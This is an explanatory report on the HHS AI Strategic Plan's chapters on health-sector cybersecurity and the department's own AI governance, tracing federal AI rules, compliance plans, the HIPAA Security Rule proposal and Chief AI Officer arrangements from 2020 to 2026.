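# The HHS AI Strategic Plan on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and the department's own use of AI

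## Federal AI rules and HHS's first compliance plan, 2020 to 2024

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the federal department responsible for public health, medical research, the regulation of drugs and medical devices, and the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programs. Its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2025) describes the department's approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in nearly 200 pages. Chapter 6 covers cyber threats to the health sector, and chapter 7 covers the department's own use of AI. HHS wrote both chapters under rules that the White House had been developing since 2020.

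HHS does most of its work through divisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and devices, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responds to health threats, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and the federal side of Medicaid. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) alone administers more than 60 programs. The department uses AI in its own operations, and it also regulates, funds and advises the companies, hospitals and state agencies that use AI in theirs. Different rules apply to each role. The federal rules on agencies' own use of AI apply when an HHS division runs a model to decide something about a patient or a benefit claim, but not when the FDA writes requirements for AI in a company's medical device.

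### The executive orders of 2020 and 2023

The oldest of these rules still in force is Executive Order (EO) 13960, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020. It sets out nine principles for AI in civilian agencies, including that it should be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly tested (Federal Register, 2020). Each year, every agency had to inventory its current and planned uses of AI, apart from classified and sensitive ones, and publish the inventory. Within 120 days of finishing it, the agency also had to draw up plans to fix or retire any uses inconsistent with the order, though it only had to "strive" to carry out those plans, as resources allowed. The order exempted research and development, which matters for HHS because the department includes the NIH.

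Congress wrote the requirement for agencies to inventory their AI uses into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which helps explain why it survived later policy changes. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the binding rules for how agencies use AI, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still cites both the order and the act. The Commerce Department continued the practice in late 2026 with its *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, whose title uses the term that a September 2026 executive order prescribed for AI.

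President Biden's EO 14110, of October 30, 2023, went much further and addressed HHS both as the department responsible for the health sector and as a user of AI. Section 8(b) gave the Secretary of HHS 90 days to set up an AI task force (Federal Register, 2023). The task force then had a year to write a strategic plan for the responsible use of AI in research, drug and device safety, healthcare delivery and financing, and public health. It was also to find guidance and resources on security standards for software, including measures against "AI-enhanced cybersecurity threats" in the sector, which is the closest the order comes to a mandate for chapter 6. Section 10.1(b), on the government's own AI, gave OMB 150 days to tell agencies what officials, boards and safeguards they needed.

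OMB published draft guidance on November 1, 2023 and took public comments until December 5, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, is dated March 28, 2024, the last of the 150 days OMB had to issue it.

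### Officials, boards and plans under M-24-10

OMB first required every agency to designate a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) within 60 days, with primary responsibility for coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting AI and managing its risks. HHS had created such a post in March 2021. The CAIO could be an existing official, such as the chief information officer, with significant expertise in AI. The 24 large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, including HHS, also had 60 days to convene an AI Governance Board. The Deputy Secretary had to chair it, with the CAIO as vice-chair, and OMB told agencies not to give either role to anyone else. The full board, including senior officials for cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budget, law and several other functions, had to meet at least twice a year.

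Each agency then had 180 days, until September 24, 2024, to publish a compliance plan or a statement that it neither used nor expected to use AI covered by M-24-10. Further plans were due every two years until 2036. The large agencies also had to produce a separate AI strategy by March 28, 2025. The yearly inventory continued, but from 2024 agencies also had to mark which of their uses could affect people's rights or safety and report how they were managing the risks.

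### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

Only AI uses that carried one of those two labels had to meet M-24-10's new safeguards. OMB defined **rights-impacting AI** as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific individual or entity. That decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to critical government resources and services, including healthcare and social services. AI is **safety-impacting** if its output triggers an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

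OMB did not define "principal basis", which leaves room for dispute about which programs are covered. A program that fixes the spelling in a caseworker's letter is plainly not covered. A model that scores benefit claims for likely fraud is harder to classify, because an agency could argue that the caseworker reads the whole file anyway and that the score is one input among several. Perhaps to limit such arguments, OMB listed 14 purposes for which it presumed an impact on safety and 14 for which it presumed an impact on rights. Both lists contain the same health entry, which includes the medically relevant functions of medical devices, diagnosis, the choice of treatment, suicide risk assessment, flagging patients for intervention and allocating care in public insurance. The rights list also covers human services work at HHS, including eligibility for benefits, the detection of benefit fraud,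 adoption matching and child protection.

The lists have a lower threshold than the definitions. A listed purpose triggers the presumption if the AI will "control or significantly influence" the outcome. A CAIO could rebut the presumption only by documenting a risk assessment of the particular system and reporting to OMB within 30 days.

### The minimum practices and the ways out of them

A use with either label had to meet a set of minimum risk management practices, and rights-impacting uses had to meet more of them.

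| | Before use | While in use |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | Impact assessment covering purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality; testing in real-world conditions; evaluation by reviewers who did not help develop the system | Ongoing monitoring; human review at least once a year; mitigation of new risks; training for operators; extra human oversight of significant decisions; public notice in plain language |
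| Further practices for rights-impacting AI | Checks for unequal performance across demographic groups, and mitigation of discrimination; consultation with affected communities | Monitoring for discrimination; notice to people who receive an adverse decision; human consideration of appeals; a way to opt out in favor of a human, where practicable |

Several practices included instructions to stop using an AI. An agency should not use an AI if the expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. It had to stop using an AI for decisions, as far as the law allowed, if it could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the practices to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia, which led to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and then to M-24-10.

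Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the noncompliant AI. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time, if the agency asked before October 15. A CAIO could also waive one or more practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

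The waiver was the weakest part of the design. The CAIO had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a yearly summary, but no one outside the agency had to approve it. The CAIO, who decided whether to grant waivers, was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. People affected by a waiver could not use M-24-10 to contest it because the memo, as OMB noted, created no rights or obligations for the public.

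### HHS's compliance plan of September 2024

HHS responded with its seven-page *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), part of which reported steps already taken. HHS had designated an acting CAIO and started hiring a permanent one. Its AI Governance Board, chaired by the Deputy Secretary, had first met in May 2024 and planned to meet again in late fall. The Office of the Chief AI Officer (OCAIO) had sent the divisions several internal memoranda on M-24-10's requirements. It had also required each division to designate a Senior Liaison for AI as its single point of contact, and called on these liaisons to help compile the 2024 inventory. HHS had begun reviewing the divisions' existing AI policies and identifying which uses might be rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

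The rest was intention. HHS named five barriers to the responsible use of AI:

- funding and procurement
- IT infrastructure
- data management
- cybersecurity
- a shortage of AI talent

The compliance plan did not explain any of the five. Its early remedies were best practices, department-wide procedures and training, none of which provides money or computing capacity. The OCAIO was still developing its criteria for applying the two labels. HHS put off three documents until fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025): the AI strategy that OMB wanted by March 2025, a standard procedure for the minimum practices, and another for waivers.

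The divisions had to meet the minimum practices by December 1, 2024, but the OCAIO planned to draw on its first year of helping them comply when it wrote its procedure. They would therefore go through the first round without a departmental procedure, using OMB's text and the OCAIO's advice.

HHS planned to check compliance through reviews it already ran, as OMB had told agencies to do wherever possible. The main one was the Authority to Operate (ATO), the formal security approval that a federal IT system needs before it runs. Making a check part of the ATO has the advantage that project teams would find it hard to skip. However, an ATO review mainly covers security, and HHS did not explain how it would adapt the review to check, for example, whether a model performs worse for some groups of patients. HHS also repeated OMB's rule that divisions must stop using non-compliant AI, but did not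 say who would order a tool switched off, or how.

### How HHS compared with other agencies

HHS met OMB's first deadlines, as did most large agencies. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, examined 266 federal agencies for Stanford University's RegLab and its partners, using public information up to October 20, 2024. They looked for each agency's CAIO on the agency's website, on AI.gov and through search engines. They reconstructed OMB's template for compliance plans from wording that recurred across agencies, turned it into 58 indicators, and scored whether each plan addressed each indicator fully, partly or not at all. They also searched budget requests and interviewed several CAIOs anonymously.

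Only 80 of the 266 agencies (30 percent) had publicly named a chief AI officer, but all 24 large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had done so. Of the 80 officers, 71 also held another senior post. All 24 large agencies published compliance plans, 19 of them by the deadline. The five late agencies were the Justice, Education and Commerce Departments, the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration, so HHS was on time. This was a marked improvement on the response to a 2019 executive order, when only 5 of 40 agencies published the required AI plans.

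The plans varied more in substance. Of the 42 agencies that published one, 37 referred to a governance body and 28 identified barriers. HHS did both. But its plan does not mention internal guidance on generative AI, which 25 agencies reported, or consulting outside experts through its governance body, which 26 agencies intended to do. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that sought funds for their CAIO's office in fiscal 2025 asked for $270,000 on average.

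These figures show only who published what, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess whether any of it was effective. Their data also stop six weeks before the December 1 deadline, so they cannot show whether HHS or any other agency applied the minimum practices. Based on their interviews, they warned of "compliance theater", in which following the rules takes precedence over substantive leadership. It is unclear from HHS's seven-page plan whether this warning applied to the department. HHS had a board and liaisons in place, but it did not yet have procedures for testing individual AI systems.

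### The January 2025 strategic plan

HHS was also preparing the sector-wide AI plan that EO 14110 had ordered. It released the plan on January 10, 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The plan was due later that month at the latest, counting from the last day the order allowed for forming the task force.

HHS organized the plan into seven domains, with a chapter for each. Five follow the department's main fields: medical research, drugs and other medical products, healthcare, human services and public health. The other two, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection (chapter 6) and internal operations (chapter 7), apply across those five. Their chapters are by far the shortest, at nine and seven pages, while each of the others has at least 24. Chapter 7 is the only one without a section headed "Action Plan".

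According to a disclaimer near the front, the plan does not modify or interpret any requirement under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Public Health Service Act or FDA regulations. It is not formal FDA guidance and establishes no rights or obligations for the public. AHA likewise saw no immediate regulatory impact. A hospital could ignore chapter 6 without breaking any rule, and a patient could not enforce chapter 7 against HHS. The binding rules on the department's own AI were still M-24-10 and the statutes behind it. Much of M-24-10 carried out an executive order that could be revoked by the new president, who took office ten days after the plan came out.

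## The plan's cybersecurity chapter and what followed, January 2025 to December 2026

Chapter 6 of the January 2025 plan (pages 163 to 171) responds to EO 14110's concern about AI-enhanced cyber threats, though it misprints the order's number as 14410. The chapter builds on HHS's December 2023 Cybersecurity Strategy. The plan was not binding, so HHS could improve the health sector's security only by other means, such as regulations, research programs and voluntary guidance. Most of these were unfinished when the plan came out.

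### AI as attackers' tool, weak point and defense

HHS described AI as a tool for both attackers and defenders, and as a new weak point in the systems that use it.

Its main example of the first was phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick people into revealing a password or opening malicious software. A large language model can write such messages fluently and tailor each one to its recipient. HHS cited an FBI warning that criminals were increasingly using AI for targeted phishing. Attackers could also use AI to re-identify anonymized patients. Researchers share medical records without names, but details such as a birth date or treatment dates may remain, and a model could match these with other data to identify the patient. The attacker could then demand money to keep the information private. HHS found this especially troubling because clinical trials and precision medicine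 rely on so many anonymized datasets. Its evidence for this threat was thin, however, because the footnote leads to news of a hack that affected 8.9 million people at the insurer Managed Care of North America, not a case of re-identification.

The second category covers attacks on medical AI itself. An attacker can alter a scan so that a diagnostic model misreads it, which may lead to the wrong treatment. An attacker can also add false records to a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. The model may then give biased or inaccurate answers wherever hospitals use it. HHS presented both as possible threats and reported no case of either harming a patient.

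For defense, HHS put most weight on automated patching: software that finds flaws in other software and repairs them before attackers can use them.

### Where the chapter's figures come from

HHS backed its account with more than a dozen statistics of uneven quality. The most reliable is a 264 percent rise in large data breaches involving ransomware from 2018 to 2022. A large breach affects 500 or more people. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files until it pays, and attackers often steal a copy of the data as well. The figure is based on breach reports made to the department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces the federal health privacy law, rather than on a survey. However, it covers all ransomware, whether or not the attackers used AI.

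HHS also wrote, without giving a source, that "novel phishing attacks" rose 135 percent in the first two months of 2023. The number matches one the security company Darktrace published that year about its own email customers. Two months of one vendor's data are weak evidence of a trend, and a new style of phishing message was not necessarily produced with AI.

The third figure is that 84 percent of critical infrastructure incidents began in a way that "could have been mitigated with best practices and security fundamentals". HHS took it from a document by IBM, which sells security services. The figure covers critical infrastructure in general, not just healthcare, and depends on someone judging afterward what would have helped.

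Other vendor figures need similar caution. HHS reported a 589 percent increase in security vulnerabilities "from 2023 to 2024", but its footnote cites a 2023 report by the security company JupiterOne, which could hardly have measured a change up to 2024. The finding that only 14 percent of healthcare IT leaders had fully staffed security teams comes from a survey by CDW, which sells IT products. Together, the statistics show that attacks on healthcare were increasing, but not how much of the increase was due to AI.

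### Ordinary precautions and the Change Healthcare attack

The 84 percent figure supports the chapter's main argument. HHS reasoned that AI may make attacks more damaging, but attackers often get in by familiar routes, so ordinary precautions still work. These include prompt patching, strong credentials and giving each user only the access they need. Organizations fail to apply them because they lack the right staff, have no common standards and find new security tools hard to install.

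The largest health data breach in US history mostly fits this argument. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between healthcare providers and insurers. In February 2024 attackers used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, confirmed this to Congress that May. The attackers released ransomware nine days after getting in. The company disconnected its systems, and providers across the country could not process claims. HHS, which did not name the company in the chapter's main text, put the number of people affected at 100 million and the possible financial impact at more than $2.5 billion. By July 2025 Change had raised its count to about 192.7 million, more than half the US population.

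The attackers did not need AI, and one basic precaution would have blocked the route they used. Most of the hospitals that went unpaid had done nothing wrong, and better security of their own would not have helped them, because the gap was at a supplier they depended on. HHS noted that 35 percent of healthcare data breaches involve third-party vendors. This supports binding rules for suppliers more than it supports advice to hospitals.

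The argument is also weaker for attacks on AI systems. Good access controls can keep intruders away from a hospital's own training data, but they don't protect a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere on poisoned data. Speed is another difficulty. According to HHS, attackers were using AI and other new tools to shorten attacks from weeks to days or even hours, so a hospital that takes a month to install a patch may be too late even if it is following its usual procedure.

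### Who is responsible for the sector's security

HHS shares information with the health sector as a partner and also regulates it. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) mainly coordinates the sector's preparation for and response to cyber incidents, working within HHS and with other agencies and industry. The powers to enforce rules lie elsewhere.

OCR can investigate an organization after a breach. In June 2026, for example, HHS (2026) announced that OCR had settled a ransomware investigation with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts. The FDA can act before a product reaches the market. Makers of medical devices that count as "cyber devices" must give the agency a software bill of materials, which lists each device's software components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the list helps identify which devices contain that component.

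HHS listed the Health Sector Coordinating Council among the "divisions and groups within HHS" but also called it a public-private partnership, which is more accurate. The council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) describes its cybersecurity group as a government-recognized industry advisory council of almost 500 healthcare organizations. The group publishes free guidance but cannot compel anyone to follow it.

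### The action plan

HHS grouped its actions under four themes and divided them into actions to date, near-term priorities and long-term priorities.

| Theme | Actions to date | Near-term priorities | Long-term priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of skilled workers | Sharing threat data with state and local governments; AI Cyber Challenge and UPGRADE, two programs for automated repair | Training for leaders and hiring managers; support for under-resourced organizations; secure data sharing | Security requirements in grants and contracts; AI threats in HHS's intelligence priorities |
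| Common standards | NIST's framework for AI risk; 2023 Cybersecurity Strategy; performance goals; proposed HIPAA Security Rule; draft guidelines on protecting AI models | Guidelines on operating after an AI system is compromised; security updates to existing rules and guidelines | None |
| Complexity | Guidelines on software bills of materials; DIGIHEALS, which adapts national security technology for healthcare | Stronger and broader certification of health software; guidelines on AI risk and procurement; a map of risks in AI supply chains; research funding | Risk indicators for software transparency |
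| Privacy trade-offs | None | Guidelines on balancing privacy against fairness and safety | None |

The "actions to date" include little finished work beyond the 2023 strategy, the performance goals and the FDA's guidelines. The Security Rule was only a proposal, and the research programs had not yet produced results. HHS attached no dates or budgets to its ten near-term priorities, so it is hard to tell when any of them is late.

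The fourth theme received the least attention, but it describes a real conflict. A hospital may want to restrict access to patient data for privacy, but also to train a model on data from as many patients as possible so that it works equally well for all of them. HHS promised guidelines on such choices but did not indicate which goal they would favor.

### Automated repair

The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, with its health counterpart ARPA-H. Teams built AI systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organizers planted flaws in widely used programs. According to DARPA, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that no one had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

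These results show that automated repair can work on open-source code, which hospitals use indirectly through many other products. Hospital equipment is harder to patch because its software often belongs to the manufacturer, and a faulty update could stop a machine that a patient needs. In May 2024, ARPA-H announced more than $50 million for a program to address this problem, called Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense (UPGRADE). The program aims to test patches on digital copies of a hospital's equipment before installing them. HHS hoped that this would make updates less uncertain and reduce manual work. If UPGRADE succeeds, hospitals could install patches much sooner, which would answer part of the objection about speed.

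### The proposed HIPAA Security Rule

The most consequential item in the chapter was a proposal to amend the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HHS announced the proposal in December 2024 and published it on January 6, 2025. The rule sets the security requirements for electronic health information. It applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, most healthcare providers, and the "business associates" that handle data for them, so it covers suppliers such as Change Healthcare.

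The current rule gives organizations considerable discretion. For example, they can decide against encryption if they document why it is not reasonable for them. The proposal would make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory, with limited exceptions. It would also require vulnerability scans at least every six months and written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. In this respect, HHS rightly concluded from its own argument that it can require basic precautions when organizations fail to take them voluntarily.

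In November 2025, the final rule was still due in May 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025), which called the rule's requirements prescriptive and strict. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda then moved the rule to "long-term actions" and listed July 2027 as the projected date, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). These dates are planning estimates that do not bind HHS, and the existing rule stays in force in the meantime.

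Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalize at least part of the proposal. HHS has taken years to finalize HIPAA changes before. It proposed one set in July 2010 and finalized it only in January 2013 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Another proposal, on coordinated care, dates from the end of President Trump's first term, lay dormant under President Biden and was revived in 2026. HHS appears to have finalized it that November, in a rule that gives patients faster access to their records and covers the sharing of health data with apps (Hughes, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, 2026). But Trump was president both when that proposal was written and when it was revived. To finalize the Security Rule proposal, his administration would have to adopt its predecessor's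 work.

It would also have to settle objections from industry. Under the proposal, encryption would have to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards", and passwords would have to follow "current authoritative source recommendations". The EHR Association represents companies that make electronic health record software. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), published on November 4, objects that HHS did not name the standards or sources it meant. The complaint is reasonable, since a company cannot easily prove compliance with an unnamed standard, but HHS could fix the problem without dropping the requirements.

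### Certification of health software

HHS's most specific near-term promise was about the voluntary certification program run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Software developers use the program to show that their products meet federal criteria. HHS wanted to strengthen the security criteria and extend the program to more products, including laboratory and telemedicine systems.

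In December 2025, under the new administration, ONC proposed nearly the opposite. Its draft rule, HTI-5, would have eliminated 34 of the program's 60 criteria, according to Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists multi-factor authentication and encryption on users' devices among the criteria to be removed. ONC also moved to withdraw unfinished proposals to update its encryption standards.

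ONC did not dispute that these protections mattered. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC reasoned that the features were already widespread or that HIPAA required them independently. The second reason was not fully convincing, because HHS had proposed its new Security Rule to make protections such as multi-factor authentication and encryption firmer requirements, and that rule was still pending.

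The final version of HTI-5, released on October 26, 2026, was much milder. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 intact, including the basic privacy and security requirements. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026. HTI-5 thus preserved the existing level of security but did not deliver the increase HHS had promised in the plan.

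In December 2024 ONC had added security requirements for algorithmic tools that support clinical decisions. It had previously left them out by mistake, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reported. Such tools would need controls on who can use them and tamper-resistant logs from January 1, 2028. HTI-5, however, abolished the "model cards" that told clinicians what data a predictive tool had learned from and how its developer had tested it. It also ended the requirement for developers to manage the risks of these tools. Model cards gave hospitals a starting point for asking where the data came from, though they would not have detected poisoned data. Removing them fits poorly with the plan's priority of mapping risks in AI supply chains, such as unvetted data.

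### Guidance from the industry

The Health Sector Coordinating Council took up part of this work. Its cybersecurity group formed an AI task group of 115 healthcare organizations in October 2024, three months before the plan came out, according to Friedman's *Health sector group previews guidance on AI challenges through cybersecurity lens* (2025). The group previewed its planned guides in November 2025 and aimed to publish them in the first quarter of 2026, according to The HIPAA Journal's *HSCC Publishes Preview of Health Sector AI Cybersecurity Risk Guidance* (2025).

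A guide to third-party AI risk and supply chain transparency followed on April 15, 2026. It covers dependence on suppliers, a problem that the Change Healthcare attack had exposed, as it applies to AI. On June 1 the Health Sector Coordinating Council published a second guide on how healthcare organizations should govern the security of their AI. It covers older machine learning models, generative AI, and agents that can act on their own, and the risks it includes are data poisoning and adversarial attacks, among others. The American Hospital Association (2026) reported calls for all healthcare organizations, vendors and suppliers to read it.

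The Council also produced a glossary of AI terms, because clinicians, compliance staff and engineers were using the same words differently. Such differences affect contracts, since a hospital and a vendor that disagree about what counts as an AI agent may also disagree about which of them must monitor it.

HHS had promised its own guidelines on how to keep operating after an attacker compromises an AI system. Staff would need to recognize that the system's outputs were wrong and have another way to do the work. The Council's June guide also covers operational resilience, but it is mainly about governance and, like all the Council's guidance, is voluntary. A large hospital system with a security team can put such a guide into practice, but a small clinic may not have anyone to read it. HHS had already identified this problem when it found that organizations often know what they should do but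 lack the means to do it.

### Cybersecurity in the December 2025 strategy

HHS's next AI strategy, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, devotes much less space to cybersecurity. None of its five pillars is about the subject, and none of its goals concerns protecting hospitals from cyberattack. In the introduction, HHS promises to "promote and ensure AI security throughout the health care and human services sector", but the strategy sets no target for this. Its only metric for security compliance measures whether AI infrastructure meets HHS's own privacy, security and governance standards.

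The strategy does not mention security training for hospital leaders, guidelines for operating with a compromised AI system, or advice on privacy trade-offs, all of which were near-term priorities eleven months earlier. It does encourage AI assistants that read patients' medical records in real time and give patients health guidance. HHS wants these assistants to be secure, but they would give more software access to sensitive records. In chapter 6, HHS had warned that the risk of breaches grows with access to health data.

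## The Chief AI Officer and the governance board, January 2025 to December 2026

In chapter 7 of the January 2025 plan (pages 172 to 178), HHS set out a department-wide approach to the AI that its divisions were already using widely, while leaving them room to experiment. The next administration kept most of the resulting structure but put more emphasis on speed and central control, and the officials running the structure changed repeatedly.

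### Who decides what under chapter 7

HHS gave the Office of the Chief AI Officer (OCAIO) primary responsibility for governing AI across the department. The office writes department-wide policies and guidelines, including advice on when AI is worth using and what steps rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses require. The divisions choose and run the AI for their own missions. They can also have their own governing bodies, policies and monitoring, with guidelines from the OCAIO.

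The AI Governance Board sits above both. The Deputy Secretary chairs it, and the Chief AI Officer (CAIO) is co-chair. The board sets priorities, gives advice and monitors progress on the plan. It also checks that policies fit HHS's principles that AI should be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Ideas from staff reach the board through the Community of Practice, a group that the OCAIO runs for employees interested in AI. Its members share what they have learned, form working groups, and raise problems that the OCAIO or the board may need to address.

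In chapter 7, HHS did not settle who decides when the OCAIO and a division disagree, for example if the NIH wanted to keep a tool that the OCAIO considered unsafe. HHS listed documenting "decision rights" among its near-term priorities, so it knew about the gap.

### Promises on buying, testing, monitoring and training

The OCAIO would work with the divisions to develop standard approaches and toolkits for procurement, and would consider adding AI-specific language to the department's acquisition regulations. It would also fund pilots and help set up "AI sandboxes", separate environments for trying out a tool before the whole department uses it. Testers would check whether an algorithm produced the desired result and whether it created new security weaknesses.

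Once a tool was in use, the OCAIO would monitor its accuracy, reliability and traceability at the department level. The Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO) remained responsible for security and would update its processes for AI. HHS also planned to consider changes to the Authority to Operate (ATO), the main check in its 2024 compliance plan.

HHS promised a hiring strategy, basic AI training for all staff and contractors, and an assessment of missing AI skills, which would inform a plan to fund ways of filling the gaps. These promises were more concrete than the 2024 compliance plan's discussion of the talent shortage. HHS had also written standard job descriptions for AI specialists so divisions could hire them faster under a special federal authority. However, chapter 7 gives no deadlines or budgets for any of its near-term priorities.

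HHS named several risks, two of which are in tension. Employees who are supposed to oversee an AI system may rely on it too much and stop checking it properly, while overly strict rules may discourage useful projects. On strict rules, HHS cited a Dutch government audit, which found that comprehensive AI assessments took enough time and money to deter agencies from using AI. HHS proposed to address both risks by matching the safeguards to the risk of each use. This is a sensible way to avoid excessive rules, but it helps less with overreliance, which can also develop with a tool that seems low-risk. The proposed monitoring would measure the tool's accuracy, not whether employees noticed its errors. HHS also warned that staff could lose skills such as customer support if AI took over the work.

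### New rules from the White House

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, ten days after HHS released the plan. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. On January 23, Trump signed EO 14179, which started a review of the policies made under EO 14110. M-24-10 therefore stayed in place until OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on April 3.

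M-25-21 kept much of the earlier memo's structure. It also requires CAIOs, governance boards and AI strategies, according to the Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-21 Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* finds similar elements in the two memos but describes the new model as more flexible and agency-driven. HHS therefore still needed a CAIO and a board, but had more say in how they worked.

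HHS responded on September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memo. Its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes a board of division leaders under Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill. The board would meet at least twice a year and "oversee all major decisions related to AI across the Department". On paper, this was a stronger role than the advice and monitoring described in chapter 7. But HHS did not define a major decision, and a board that may meet only twice a year can easily miss one. The compliance plan also promised a policy on generative AI and a review of existing IT policies, partly to remove "burdensome and unmandated directives".

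### The December 2025 strategy

HHS announced its new AI strategy in December 2025, although the last page gives September 30 as the date of issue. The strategy has five pillars:

- governance and risk management
- shared infrastructure
- workforce development
- research
- care and public health

In it, HHS blames "federated governance", in which each division largely runs its own affairs, for duplicated spending and poor sharing. To fix this, HHS proposes "OneHHS", which would give all divisions common data, computing power, AI models and places to test them.

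Under OneHHS, divisions could still buy or build tools for their own missions, but HHS would favor shared platforms over separate ones when funding them and might drop tools that few people used. The January 2025 plan had also sought to balance central coordination with local flexibility, but a division now has more reason to justify having its own tools.

| Subject | January 2025 plan | Compliance plan and strategy of late 2025 |
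|---|---|---|
| CAIO | Permanent official | Acting official, also the Chief Information Officer |
| Board | Deputy Secretary as chair; advice, priorities and monitoring | Deputy Secretary as chair; oversight of "all major decisions" |
| Links with divisions | Community of Practice and working groups | Group of senior division leaders; communities of practice |
| Procurement | Standard approaches and toolkits | Contracts that avoid dependence on one vendor and bar training on HHS data without consent |
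| Testing | AI sandboxes | Shared testbeds |
| Monitoring | Accuracy, reliability and traceability | Performance, security, cost and value |
| Security approval | Possible updates to the ATO for AI | Faster ATO for AI products |
| Training | Basic training for everyone; skills assessment | Training by role and level; a talent lead to identify gaps |
| Review of the governance structure | Regular, for example yearly | None stated |

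Most provisions have a successor, and some of the new ones are more specific. The contract terms, for example, improve on the earlier promise of toolkits. HHS also suggested ways to measure progress, such as the share of high-impact uses with completed assessments or the time saved in each role, but it set no targets.

The emphasis changed more than the list of provisions. The January plan treated excessive rules as one risk among several. In the new strategy's opening letter, O'Neill complains of "administrative red tape", and HHS encourages a "try-first" culture among staff. The strategy does not mention overreliance. The faster ATO matters too, because HHS also uses that process to check its AI safeguards. A quicker review could remove pointless delay or leave reviewers less time to find a problem.

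### Whether HHS withdrew the January 2025 plan

HHS appears to have superseded the plan without formally withdrawing it. Neither the September compliance plan nor the December strategy mentions it, and O'Neill introduced the strategy as "version 1.0". The compliance plan does repeat one sentence from the January plan without credit, Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm's statement that the department's optimism about AI was "tempered with a deep sense of responsibility". An NIH website hosts a copy of the January plan at an address dated March 2025, two months after the change of administration.

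HHS had no legal need to withdraw the plan, which was non-binding, and the order requiring the plan had been revoked. The December strategy also met a different requirement, the one in M-25-21 for an agency AI strategy. But in practice HHS now works from the new strategy, and the Deputy CAIO's duties include carrying it out.

### Five years of Chief AI Officers

Oki Mek became the department's first chief AI officer in 2021 and left in February 2022 after one year in the role, according to *HHS taps new CIO as AI chief departs* (Becker's Hospital Review). By mid-2024 the job was open again, and Micky Tripathi, the National Coordinator for Health IT, was filling in while HHS looked for a permanent officer, according to *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official* (FedScoop).

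In July 2024 HHS moved the post to Tripathi's own office, ONC. It renamed the office and gave it a new technology unit for the CAIO, the chief technology officer and the chief data officer. Tripathi explained that the office already had an "informal role" in the department's technology and data policy and that the change would streamline this work, according to Healthcare Dive's *HHS reorganizes technology functions, renames ONC*. The CAIO would set rules for HHS's own AI and coordinate the department's approach to AI in the healthcare sector. Tripathi wanted clear policies so that employees would not "shy away from" AI for fear of breaking a rule, according to *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*.

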